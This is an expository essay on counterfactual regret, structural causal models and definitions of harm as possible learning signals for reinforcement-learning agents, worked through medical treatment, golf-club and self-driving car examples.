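# Counterfactual regret as a learning signal for avoiding harmful actions in reinforcement learning

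## Actions, outcomes and causal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Counterfactual regret adds a comparison between the outcome of an action and the outcome another action would have had in the same circumstances. People often make this comparison. A doctor whose patient dies after an operation may ask whether the patient would have lived without it, and may operate less readily next time. Could an artificial agent learn not to harm people in the same way?

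The answer depends on whether gains in some cases may cancel losses in others, and on how much the agent knows about the causes of an outcome. Stating these points exactly requires some terms from reinforcement learning and causal inference.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t, the agent observes a state Sₜ, which contains all the information from the past that is relevant to predicting what comes next. It takes an action Aₜ, receives a reward Rₜ and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. The MDP consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the average reward for each action in each state. The agent follows a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

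The rewards add up to the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a shop manager who each day sees whether the stockroom is full, decides whether to order more, and books a profit. The manager's usual decisions bring in an average of 0.1 a day, while an automated policy brings in 0.82. With γ = 0.9, the expected returns are 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 for the manager and 0.82/(1 − 0.9) = 8.2 for the policy.

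The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Many learning algorithms estimate action values and shift the policy towards actions with high values. When there is only one decision, such as a single prescription for a single patient, the return is one reward and the action value is the expected reward.

An action value averages over everything the agent does not control, such as customers' demand or a patient's genes. An agent that has only action values therefore cannot distinguish between two actions with the same average, even if their outcomes differ in individual cases.

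### Structural causal models

An MDP gives the probability of each next state but not how the action and chance together produce it. A structural causal model (SCM) adds that mechanism. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) illustrate the idea in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* with Alice, who has job offers from two companies. She joins the one with the higher salary, despite an awkward feeling at the interview, and a month later she thinks she chose wrongly. How the job turns out depends on her choice and on many facts about the two companies, such as working conditions, that she cannot influence and mostly could not see.

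Those background facts are the exogenous noise, written ε here. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word for them, since they may matter more than anything Alice does. It means only that they come from outside the model and that her action does not change them. An SCM then has these parts:

- a set of variables, such as the action and the outcome
- for each variable, a deterministic function (its mechanism) that computes the variable from its direct causes and the noise
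- a probability distribution over the noise

All the chance sits in the noise. Once ε and the action are fixed, so is the outcome. In an MDP, the step from one state to the next becomes

Sₜ₊₁ = f(Sₜ, Aₜ, εₜ)

and Buesing and colleagues show that such a rewriting always exists, even when the agent sees the state only in part.

An intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the other mechanisms and the noise unchanged. The simplest kind, usually written do(A = a), sets the action to a chosen value regardless of what would normally have determined it. Replacing one policy with another is also an intervention. The potential outcome Yₐ(ε) is the outcome that action a would produce for a given value of the noise, ε. Alice has two potential outcomes, one for each company, and comparing them "in the same circumstances" means using the same ε for both.

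Rewriting an MDP as an SCM involves choosing a mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but different answers to counterfactual questions. Balke and Pearl (2013) give a small example in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes too 90% of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight neither of them came, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. Two explanations that fit these frequencies give different answers. If Bob misses her parties only because he is ill or has work to finish, the probability that he would have come is about 90%. Suppose instead that he misses them because he is occasionally angry at Ann and then does the opposite of whatever she does. An angry Bob would have come tonight, since Ann did not, so his absence shows that he was not angry, and the probability is 100%.

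### Three levels of causal question

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels.

| Level | Typical question | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y given do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y had the action been x, given that it was x′ and the outcome was y′) |

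Someone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below it. The reverse fails in general.

The difference between association and intervention is the familiar one between correlation and causation. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use a hypothetical clinic to show an extreme case. Patients' ages are rescaled and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A physician gives the better of two drugs only to the oldest fifth and the worse drug to everyone else. Patients recover on the better drug if their age is below 0.4, and on the worse drug if it is below a lower cut-off, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on the better drug recovers, because everyone who receives it is too old, while 37.5% of those on the worse drug do. An agent that learned from the records alone would therefore pick the worse drug, even though 40% of patients would recover if all of them received the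 better drug, against 30% if all received the worse one.

An agent that chooses its own actions avoids this problem because it sees what follows when it acts. For that reason, *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. An ordinary MDP also stays at a single level. Its transition probabilities and average rewards describe either what someone observed or what would follow from an intervention, but not counterfactuals.

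Counterfactual questions concern a case that has already happened, and we answer them using what happened as evidence. Courts ask such questions when they decide whether an injury would have occurred without the defendant's action. Regret is also counterfactual, because it concerns what else the agent could have done in the same case.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to distinguish the interventional level from the counterfactual level. Half of the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of those recover anyway, so the recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, so its recovery rate is also 80%. An agent whose reward is 1 for a recovery and 0 for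 a death assigns both treatments an action value of 0.8 and has no reason to prefer either.

To see what this tie conceals, one needs an SCM. Richens and colleagues write treatment 2 with two background factors. Half of the patients are robust, which means that they recover if nobody treats them. A fifth are allergic to treatment 2. Writing 1 for recovery and 0 for death, the mechanisms are:

- Y₀ = 1 if the patient is robust, and 0 otherwise (no treatment)
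- Y₂ = 1 if the patient is not allergic, and 0 otherwise (treatment 2)

Another factor, resistance to treatment 1, affects 40% of patients and has no effect under treatment 2. Richens and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, so a robust patient is as likely to be allergic as any other. Robustness and allergy together give four kinds of patient.

| Kind of patient | Share | Without treatment | With treatment 2 |
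|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, allergic | 10% | lives | dies |
| Robust, not allergic | 40% | lives | lives |
| Not robust, allergic | 10% | dies | dies |
| Not robust, not allergic | 40% | dies | lives |

Suppose a patient received treatment 2 and died. Computing whether she would have lived without it takes three steps, which the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as abduction, action and prediction.

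1. **Infer the noise from what happened.** Only allergic patients die under treatment 2, so she was allergic. Her death carries no information about whether she was robust, because the two factors are independent. That probability stays at one half.
2. **Replace the action.** Set the action to "no treatment" and keep the noise as inferred: allergic for certain, robust with probability one half.
3. **Predict the outcome.** An untreated patient lives if she is robust, and the allergy no longer matters. The probability that she would have lived is one half.

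Half of the 20% of patients who die under treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived untreated. The figure of one half assumes independence, and we cannot tell from the recovery rates of 50% and 80% whether that assumption is true.

The same steps work for a long sequence of actions. The agent infers the noise at every step of a recorded episode, changes one action or the whole policy, and reruns the mechanisms with the same noise. Any difference in return between the actual and imagined episodes then comes from the change in action or policy. The survey's example is the video game Breakout, where a player may position the paddle well or badly many moves before its position affects the score.

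If we apply the three steps to every patient who took treatment 2, survivors included, and average the answers, we get the recovery rate without treatment. Half of the 20% who died would have lived untreated, and so would the robust half of the 80% who survived, so the average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Buesing and colleagues prove more generally that, if the model is correct, counterfactual predictions averaged over the observed cases agree with what would follow from actually taking the other action. An experiment can therefore measure this average without counterfactuals. Counterfactuals add information about how each patient's outcomes under the two actions pair up, in particular that 10% of patients die with treatment 2 and would have lived without it.

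### Why no trial observes both outcomes

Nobody can observe that pairing directly. Once a doctor has treated a patient, one potential outcome has occurred and the other stays unobserved. Pearl notes that researchers in a drug trial cannot rerun the experiment on the people who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. This is obvious for patients who died, but giving a survivor a different treatment if the disease returns does not help much either. By then the patient is older and has already been through one course of treatment, so ε is no longer the same.

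Randomised trials solve this problem for averages. If chance alone decides who receives treatment 2, the untreated group represents what would have happened to the treated group as a whole without it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) states that randomisation reveals the distribution of each potential outcome separately, which is enough for an average treatment effect, but not their joint distribution. The joint distribution is how often each combination of the two outcomes occurs in the same person.

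With enough patients, a trial comparing treatment 2 with no treatment could measure the survival rates in the table's two columns, 50% and 80%, to any desired precision. But the shares of patients in the four rows would remain unknown, because the trial observes only one of the two outcomes for each patient.

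## Regret in a single decision

Regret over treatment 2 depends on what would have happened to the same patient without it, which we can't observe in any trial. We can still calculate the average of some kinds of regret from the recovery rates alone. For others, we need to know how many patients fall into each of the four rows.

### Three kinds of regret

Let U(a, ε) be the utility of action a when the exogenous noise is ε. Utility measures how good the outcome is. In the treatment example, it is 1 for recovery and 0 for death. Let r be the reference action, the alternative we compare with a. Let M(ε) be the highest utility any available action would give for that ε.

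- **Signed regret** is R(a, ε) = U(r, ε) − U(a, ε). It is negative when the action taken did better than the reference would have done.
- **One-sided regret** is R⁺(a, ε) = max{0, U(r, ε) − U(a, ε)}. It counts the same losses but sets every gain to zero.
- **Hindsight regret** is H(a, ε) = M(ε) − U(a, ε). It is never negative, because M(ε) is the best that any action could have achieved.

Three patients who receive treatment 2 show how signed, one-sided and hindsight regret differ. Signed and one-sided regret are measured against no treatment, while hindsight regret also takes treatment 1 into account.

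| Patient given treatment 2 | Signed | One-sided | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies, would have lived untreated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives, would have died untreated | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dies, and only treatment 1 would have saved her | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Before and after the outcome

The formulas require the value of ε, which a doctor does not know. After seeing the outcome, she can average the regret over the values of ε that are still possible. If a patient dies under treatment 2, the probability that he would have lived untreated is 0.5, so the expected regret is 0.5, whether signed or one-sided. If he survives, the probability that he would have lived untreated is also 0.5. The signed regret is 0 if he would have lived and −1 if he would have died, so its average is −0.5. The one-sided regret is 0 in both cases.

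Before acting, the doctor does not know the outcome either, so she also averages over outcomes. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, so its expected signed regret is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3. Its expected one-sided regret is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues use the same two steps to define the harm an action caused, given what happened, and then the harm expected before acting.

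People may regret an action only if they know, rather than think it probable, that another would have turned out better. Bonanno (2021) assumes this in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*. On this account, a researcher who gets a paper into one journal has nothing to regret, because she does not know whether a more prestigious journal would also have accepted it. The three definitions above do not depend on what anyone finds out, so if the more prestigious journal would have accepted the paper, her hindsight regret is positive even if she never learns this.

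A good decision can still lead to a large regret after the outcome. A doctor who has only treatment 2 to offer raises the patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80% by using it. If the patient turns out to be allergic and dies, but would have lived untreated, the regret is 1. With the same information, the doctor should still treat the next patient. Conversely, a doctor who withholds treatment from a patient who then recovers has made a poor decision and been lucky. An agent has to average regret over many cases, because if it changed its policy after every regretted outcome, it would be learning from chance. These averages behave very differently for the three kinds of regret.

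### Why expected signed regret ranks actions as expected utility does

Suppose an agent chooses the action with the lowest expected signed regret. The expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations, so

E[R(a, ε)] = E[U(r, ε)] − E[U(a, ε)]

If the reference r is the same whichever action we are evaluating, then E[U(r, ε)] is a constant. Call it c. Expected regret is c − E[U(a, ε)], which is lowest exactly when expected utility is highest. The rest of the ranking agrees as well, since for any two actions a and b

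E[R(a, ε)] − E[R(b, ε)] = E[U(b, ε)] − E[U(a, ε)]

The agent therefore has the same preferences as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and by the same margins.

The proof also holds if the reference is a policy instead of a single action, or if it varies with the patient's medical history. If the agent's own inclination carries information about the patient, we condition every expectation on that inclination, and the algebra is unchanged. A similar result holds for sequences of actions. Medicine already uses a version of the single-decision case, the average treatment effect. This is the expected outcome with a treatment minus the expected outcome with a placebo, which is the negative of expected signed regret against the placebo. Richens and colleagues note that choosing the treatment with the largest effect is the same as choosing the one with the best expected outcome.

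Hindsight regret looks like an exception, because the action that would have been best differs from patient to patient. But for any one patient M(ε) is the same number whichever action we are evaluating, provided that the set of available actions is fixed. Hence

E[H(a, ε)] = E[M(ε)] − E[U(a, ε)]

and E[M(ε)] is again a constant. In the treatment example, the only patients who die whatever the doctor does are those who are not robust, resist treatment 1 and are allergic to treatment 2. They make up 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% of the total, so E[M(ε)] = 0.96.

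| Action | Expected utility | Signed regret against no treatment | One-sided regret against no treatment | Hindsight regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Under expected utility, signed regret and hindsight regret, the two treatments are equal and both are 0.3 better than no treatment, so only one-sided regret distinguishes between them.

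The hindsight regret of 0.16 remains even when the doctor decides as well as her information allows. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) equates the expected hindsight regret of the best decision made in advance with the expected value of perfect information, a standard quantity in decision analysis. Here it is the value of a test that would reveal every patient's robustness, resistance and allergy before treatment, which would raise the recovery rate from 80% to 96%. Without such a test, training on hindsight regret cannot reduce that regret below 0.16.

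### Counting only the losses

To see why one-sided regret behaves differently, we can rewrite it as

R⁺(a, ε) = max{U(r, ε), U(a, ε)} − U(a, ε)

The comparison is now with the better of two outcomes, one of which is the outcome of the action we are evaluating, so the average of the better outcome depends on the action. For treatment 1, 80% of patients would live with the treatment, without it, or both, and subtracting the 80% recovery rate leaves 0. For treatment 2, that share is 90%, which leaves 0.1.

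Richens and colleagues interpret one-sided regret against a default as harm. They define benefit in the same way, but count gains instead of losses. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so the difference is 0.3 for both. Because expected utility depends only on this difference, an agent that maximises it will accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for an equal extra benefit.

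An agent that subtracts λ times the one-sided regret from expected utility rejects that exchange. It values treatment 1 at 0.8 and treatment 2 at 0.8 − 0.1λ, so it prefers treatment 1 for any positive λ. If treatment 1 were unavailable and λ were above 3, the agent would leave the patient untreated, which it values at 0.5, even though the risk of death would be 50% rather than the 20% under treatment 2.

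Truncation has this effect only because every action is compared with the default. The default's one-sided regret against itself is always zero, while every other action is penalised for the cases in which it does worse than the default. If two actions each serve as the reference for the other, one-sided regret equals hindsight regret and again ranks them by expected utility.

A reference that changes with the action can also alter the ranking, even without truncation. Suppose we compare treatment 1 with no treatment, but treatment 2 with treatment 1, because we think a doctor should try the milder option first. Expected signed regret is then −0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for treatment 2, so treatment 1 is preferable. A trial can provide both figures because each is a difference between two averages.

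*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows which objectives of this kind a trial can evaluate. It assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment assignment is unrelated to potential outcomes, as in a randomised trial. The data then determine the expected loss, making it identifiable, if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one potential outcome. Signed regret is such a sum, but one-sided regret is not, because whether a death counts depends on two potential outcomes together. With more than two possible decisions, additive losses do not in general have an equivalent among ordinary losses, which depend only on the action and its actual outcome. The comparison with a milder treatment is an example.

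### Regret theory

Another way to break the equivalence is to give large regrets more than proportional weight. Economists first proposed this to explain how people choose. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, began from evidence that people's choices between uncertain sums of money do not always maximise expected utility. He suggested that money alone may be too thin a description of what happens to them. Someone who discovers that another option would have been better may feel a sense of loss, and may give up some money to avoid it. Loomes and Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In their version a person prefers a to b when

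E[Q(U(a, ε) − U(b, ε))] > 0

where Q(−x) = −Q(x). If Q(x) = x, this is expected utility. For someone averse to regret, Q rises more and more steeply as x grows, so one large regret outweighs several small ones with the same total.

A lottery ticket that costs 2 dollars and pays 100 dollars with a probability of 1% loses the buyer one dollar on average. A buyer regrets 2 dollars in 99% of cases, and a person who declines regrets 98 dollars in the other 1%. If large regrets get no extra weight, the expected regret is 1.98 for buying and 0.98 for declining, and the difference equals the expected loss of one dollar. If we square each regret first, the values become 3.96 and 96.04, so buying has the much lower expected regret. The numbers are identical for an insurance policy that costs 2 dollars and covers a 1% risk of losing 100. Regret aversion therefore explains why one person might buy both,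 whereas a dislike of risk explains only the insurance.

Regret aversion, however, gives no reason to prefer either treatment over the other. Of all patients, 16% would live with treatment 1 but die with treatment 2, and another 16% would live with treatment 2 but die with treatment 1. Every regret has the same size, one life, so the regrets cancel out however steeply Q rises. Unlike treatment 1, treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived untreated, but comparing only the two treatments leaves that out.

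The main objection to regret theory is that it can violate transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Consider three options with equally likely states of the world:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Between A and B, choosing A risks a regret of 1 in two states, and choosing B risks a regret of 2 in one state. The squared regrets add up to 2 for A and 4 for B, so a person who minimizes the sum of squared regrets prefers A. By the same calculation, she prefers B to C and C to A. If she will pay a little for each exchange she prefers, a trader can move her from B to A, then to C, and then back to B, leaving her with the option she started with and less money.

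These preferences also depend entirely on which outcomes occur together. Each option yields 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so experiments on each one separately would find no difference between them. *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (Bell, 1983) considers cases where the decision maker does not know the joint distribution, and cases where she never learns what the forgone options would have produced.

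Defenders of the theory accept the cycle and deny that it is irrational. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) derives a form of regret theory from axioms similar to those Savage used for expected utility, but without transitivity. If regret is part of what a person experiences, then having A after giving up B is a different outcome from having A after giving up C, so preferences between pairs of options need not be transitive. For choices among more than two options, Sugden lets the preference between any two depend on what else is available. When A, B and C are all available, the squared hindsight regrets add up to 5 for each, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. This defence seems reasonable for a person who will feel the regret. It is harder to apply to a doctor's software, because the software feels no regret and the patients are affected only by the treatment they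 receive.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed the minimax regret rule in 1951 for a person who doesn't have the probabilities used so far. Under this rule, the person finds the largest hindsight regret that each action could produce and takes the action for which it is smallest. Bonanno illustrates the rule with these payoffs in dollars, treating each dollar as one unit of utility.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Regret in each state | Largest regret |
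|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0, 20, 5 | 20 |
| a₂ | 1 | 30 | 1 | 9, 0, 6 | 9 |
| a₃ | 4 | 18 | 7 | 6, 12, 0 | 12 |

The rule recommends a₂. It assumes the person will learn which state occurred, and Bonanno shows that the recommendation can change if she learns only her own payoff. Someone who takes a₁ and receives 10 dollars cannot tell state 1, where a₁ was best, from state 2, where she missed 20 dollars. If regret requires knowledge, her largest possible regret from a₁ falls to 5, and she should take a₁. Experiments that Bonanno reviews suggest that people do protect themselves from regret in this way. In one by Larrick and Boles, job recruits were more likely to accept a low offer when agreeing meant they would never find out what their best alternative was worth. An agent trained to reduce only the regret it discovers could have the same incentive to avoid information.

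Minimax regret can also depend on irrelevant alternatives. Adding a fourth action that pays 0, 0 and 18 to the table raises the best possible payoff in state 3 from 7 to 18, and the largest regrets of the first three actions become 20, 17 and 12. The rule now recommends a₃ instead of a₂ because of an action it would never select, since the new action's own largest regret is 30. Expected hindsight regret still ranks the original three actions in the same order, because the new action adds 11 to the regret of each in state 3 and so raises their expected regrets equally.

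*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954, has a chapter on objections to minimax rules, including that they do not produce a simple ordering of actions. In a preface written in 1971, Savage went further and listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. By then he thought personal probabilities, a person's own degrees of belief, were the best basis for statistical decisions.

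Supporters of minimax regret can reply that changing the available actions changes what a person could miss out on, so her choice may reasonably change too. They can also cite Milnor and later theorists, who derived the rule from explicit axioms for decisions without probabilities. How much this derivation helps depends on whether the decision maker has probabilities to use. The doctor in the treatment example does have them, and the rule cannot help her choose. Under every option, including no treatment, a patient could die whom another option would have saved, so the largest regret is 1 for all three.

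## When regret amounts to harm

Hindsight regret is 1 both for a doctor whose drug kills a patient who would have recovered untreated and for a doctor who withholds a drug that would have saved a patient. The maxim "first, do no harm" depends on telling these two cases apart, which requires a definition of harm, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley, who called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with a more coherent one.

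### The counterfactual comparative account

The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula by replacing "not performed it" with a specific default action, r. If action a led to outcome y, its harm and benefit are

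h(a, y) = E[max{0, U(r, ε) − U(a, ε)} given a and y]

b(a, y) = E[max{0, U(a, ε) − U(r, ε)} given a and y]

Harm is therefore one-sided regret averaged over the noise still possible after y, provided that r is a default and U is the affected person's utility.

The link between an action's expected harm E[h(a)], its expected benefit E[b(a)] and its expected utility follows from an identity that holds for any numbers u and v:

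max{0, u − v} − max{0, v − u} = u − v

Setting u = U(a, ε) and v = U(r, ε) and averaging over the noise gives the harm-benefit theorem:

E[b(a)] − E[h(a)] = E[U(a, ε)] − E[U(r, ε)]

A trial can measure the right-hand side but not the two terms on the left. Suppose allergies were more common among robust patients, so that the share of all patients who would have lived untreated but were killed by treatment 2 was 15% instead of 10%. The share who would have died untreated but were saved would then be 45% instead of 40%, and the survival rates in the trial would be the same.

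### Whose utility counts

Richens and colleagues measure harm in the utility of the person affected, and they allow the agent to pursue a different objective. This matters in reinforcement learning because designers choose the reward and may leave that person out of it. For example, a hospital might reward its scheduling software for every bed it frees. If the software discharges a patient early and she dies at home of a complication that the nurses would have caught, the one-sided regret measured in reward is 0, because keeping her would have earned less. The regret measured in her own utility is 1. Training on regret measured in reward would therefore not make the software more careful with patients.

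When an action affects several people, the result also depends on whether we add up their utilities before or after calculating harm. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses the familiar example of a hospital that could save five patients by taking the organs of Billy, a healthy passer-by. If we add up everyone's utility first, the operation gains four lives compared with leaving everyone alone, and the one-sided regret of the total is 0. If we compute harm separately for each person, the patients' gains do not cancel the loss of Billy's life. Even a sum of individual harms can miss how the harm is distributed. A policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they were chosen at random.

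### Which default

The choice of default can reverse a verdict. These are the expected harms of the three options in the treatment example, using the same SCM as before:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0 |

Withholding treatment 1 causes no harm if the default is to do nothing. If treatment 1 is standard care, withholding it causes a harm of 0.3, because 30% of patients are neither robust nor resistant to the treatment and die without it. Richens and colleagues think the right figure depends on who withholds the treatment. A doctor who withholds it when guidelines require it harms the patient, while a bystander with no duty of care fails to benefit her, which may still be wrong.

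The same reasoning handles the omission problem, a standard objection to the counterfactual comparative account. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Alice harmed him. With "no gift" as the default, the harm is 0. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

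Hindsight regret cannot make this distinction because it has no default. It is positive whenever Alice could have given Bob something he wanted. In the treatment example, it is 0.46 whether a doctor or a bystander leaves the patient untreated.

The formula does not determine which default is correct, so Richens and colleagues treat the default as an input, like the choice of control group in a trial. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, object to the usual choice of no treatment. Under that default, only a doctor who gives a drug can do harm, even though withholding it from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would cure both save a life. They add that the standard for risky treatments in medical ethics is due care, which often rests on average outcomes in trials. A doctor can meet that standard even though some of her patients would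 have done better untreated.

Under their alternative, interventionist harm, a treatment is harmful if its expected utility, given what is known about the patient, is lower than that of no treatment. This means its expected signed regret is positive. A trial can establish this, but an agent that minimised expected signed regret would be indifferent between treatments 1 and 2.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that counterfactual and interventionist analyses always agree about harm, and that supporters of either will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. That cannot be true of an agent that gives harm enough extra weight to withhold treatment 2 when it is the only treatment available.

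A default that changes as better options appear causes a different problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, illustrate it with a hypothetical choice for patients with latent tuberculosis. They score outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
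| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many people as they harm, regardless of how the outcomes pair up within patients. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches treatments whenever the switch helps at least as many people as it harms will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

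Sawant and Stensrud conclude that expected utility is the safer guide because it never produces such a cycle. But the cycle arises only because strong antibiotics became the default for the second comparison. If the default is always no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients, weak ones harm at least two thirds, and the ranking is consistent. A learner that used its own latest policy as the default could cycle between policies in the same way.

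The example also relies on the harm rate, which ignores how much worse off each person is. If the outcomes under different options are independent, weak antibiotics harm 69% of patients compared with no treatment and strong ones harm 42%. But weak antibiotics leave each of those patients one point worse off and strong ones leave them two points worse off, so the expected harm is 0.69 for weak antibiotics and 0.83 for strong ones. Between the two drugs, a learner that minimises the harm rate would favour strong antibiotics, while one that minimises counterfactual harm would favour weak ones.

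The reference can also be chosen by average performance instead of custom or duty. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a person as harmed if the action that is better on average gives her a worse outcome than the alternative would have. Under this definition, treatment 2 has a harm rate of 10% compared with no treatment, and withholding it never counts as harm. The definition does not apply to treatments 1 and 2 as a pair, because neither is better on average.

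### A robbery that would have happened anyway

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Alice did not harm him, though most people would say that she did. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because Alice's theft forestalls another cause of the same loss. An agent that learned to avoid harm only in this counterfactual sense would have no reason to avoid causing damage that someone else was about to cause.

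Richens and colleagues reply that Alice's theft affects Bob along two causal paths. It takes his clubs, and it stops Eve from taking them. In their SCM, Eve steals the clubs exactly when Alice does not, and Bob keeps them only if neither woman steals them. We can calculate the direct harm as follows:

1. Note what happened: Alice stole the clubs and Eve did not.
2. Change Alice's action to the default, which is not stealing.
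3. Leave Eve's action as it was, and work out what happens to Bob.

Bob keeps his clubs in this calculation, so the direct harm is 1. The total harm, which includes Eve's response to the change, is 0.

It can be hard to know whether to use direct or total harm. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who takes 1 dollar from Bob, which prevents a more skilled thief from taking 2, with a woman who shoots Bob dead because that is the only way to spare him death by torture. The causal models are identical apart from the labels. In both, the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0, yet only the thief seems to have harmed Bob. They conclude that the question "did she harm him?" is ambiguous until we say which causal paths count. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the modeller tailor the answer, and they ask for a principled way of choosing paths.

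A designer would face the same choice with a self-driving car. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and has no time to alert Bob, its driver. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him much less severely than staying on course would have. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other vehicle. With staying on course as the default, hitting the fence causes no total harm. The direct harm is 0.5, because we hold fixed that the car did not hit the other vehicle. If the car's objective subtracts λ times the direct harm, hitting the fence scores 0.5 − 0.5λ and staying on course scores 0. For any λ above 1, the car would stay on course and injure Bob more severely.

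### Harm as falling below a default utility

Beckers and colleagues avoid choosing paths by basing harm on a formal definition of actual causation that Halpern developed from earlier work with Pearl. On this definition, action a rather than a′ caused outcome o rather than o′ if a and o happened and o′ would have happened under a′, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. A further condition excludes irrelevant parts of a cause. Alice's theft passes this test because Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had not stolen them and Eve had still done nothing.

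They also replace the default action with a default utility, d, which represents what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it caused an outcome worse than d and the contrasting outcome o′ would have been better for her. The amount of harm is

max{0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)}

for whichever alternative makes this largest. They illustrate it with a restaurant bill of 100 dollars, where a 20-dollar tip is customary. If utility is the tip divided by 100, d is 0.2. A customer with 30 dollars in her wallet who tips 20 does no harm, although the waiter would have preferred 30. A customer who has only 5 dollars and gives all of it does no harm either, since she could not have done better. If she gives 1 dollar, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

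*Quantifying Harm* applies this account to the two treatments, with being cured as the default utility. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients who die under it, because it kills them before the disease can. Treatment 1 harms 16%, the patients who die under it but whom treatment 2 would have saved. By the same reasoning, leaving patients untreated harms 46%. The figures for treatment 1 and no treatment equal their hindsight regret. A high default utility therefore counts as harm the missed benefits that a default action can exclude.

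### Objections to both accounts

Beckers and colleagues object to a default of no treatment mainly because it implies that a doctor who never treats anyone does no harm. If harm were all that mattered, she should leave patients to the disease rather than give them treatment 2. This is a good argument against minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues subtract harm from expected utility, and their agent abandons treatment 2 only when λ is above 3.

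Beckers and colleagues also describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medication to a patient who has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If standard practice is the default, the doctor's action matches it and the measured harm is 0, although she clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is a basis for comparison, and that using an action as the default does not mean it is harmless. To find out what the drug did to the patient, we should compare it with no treatment.

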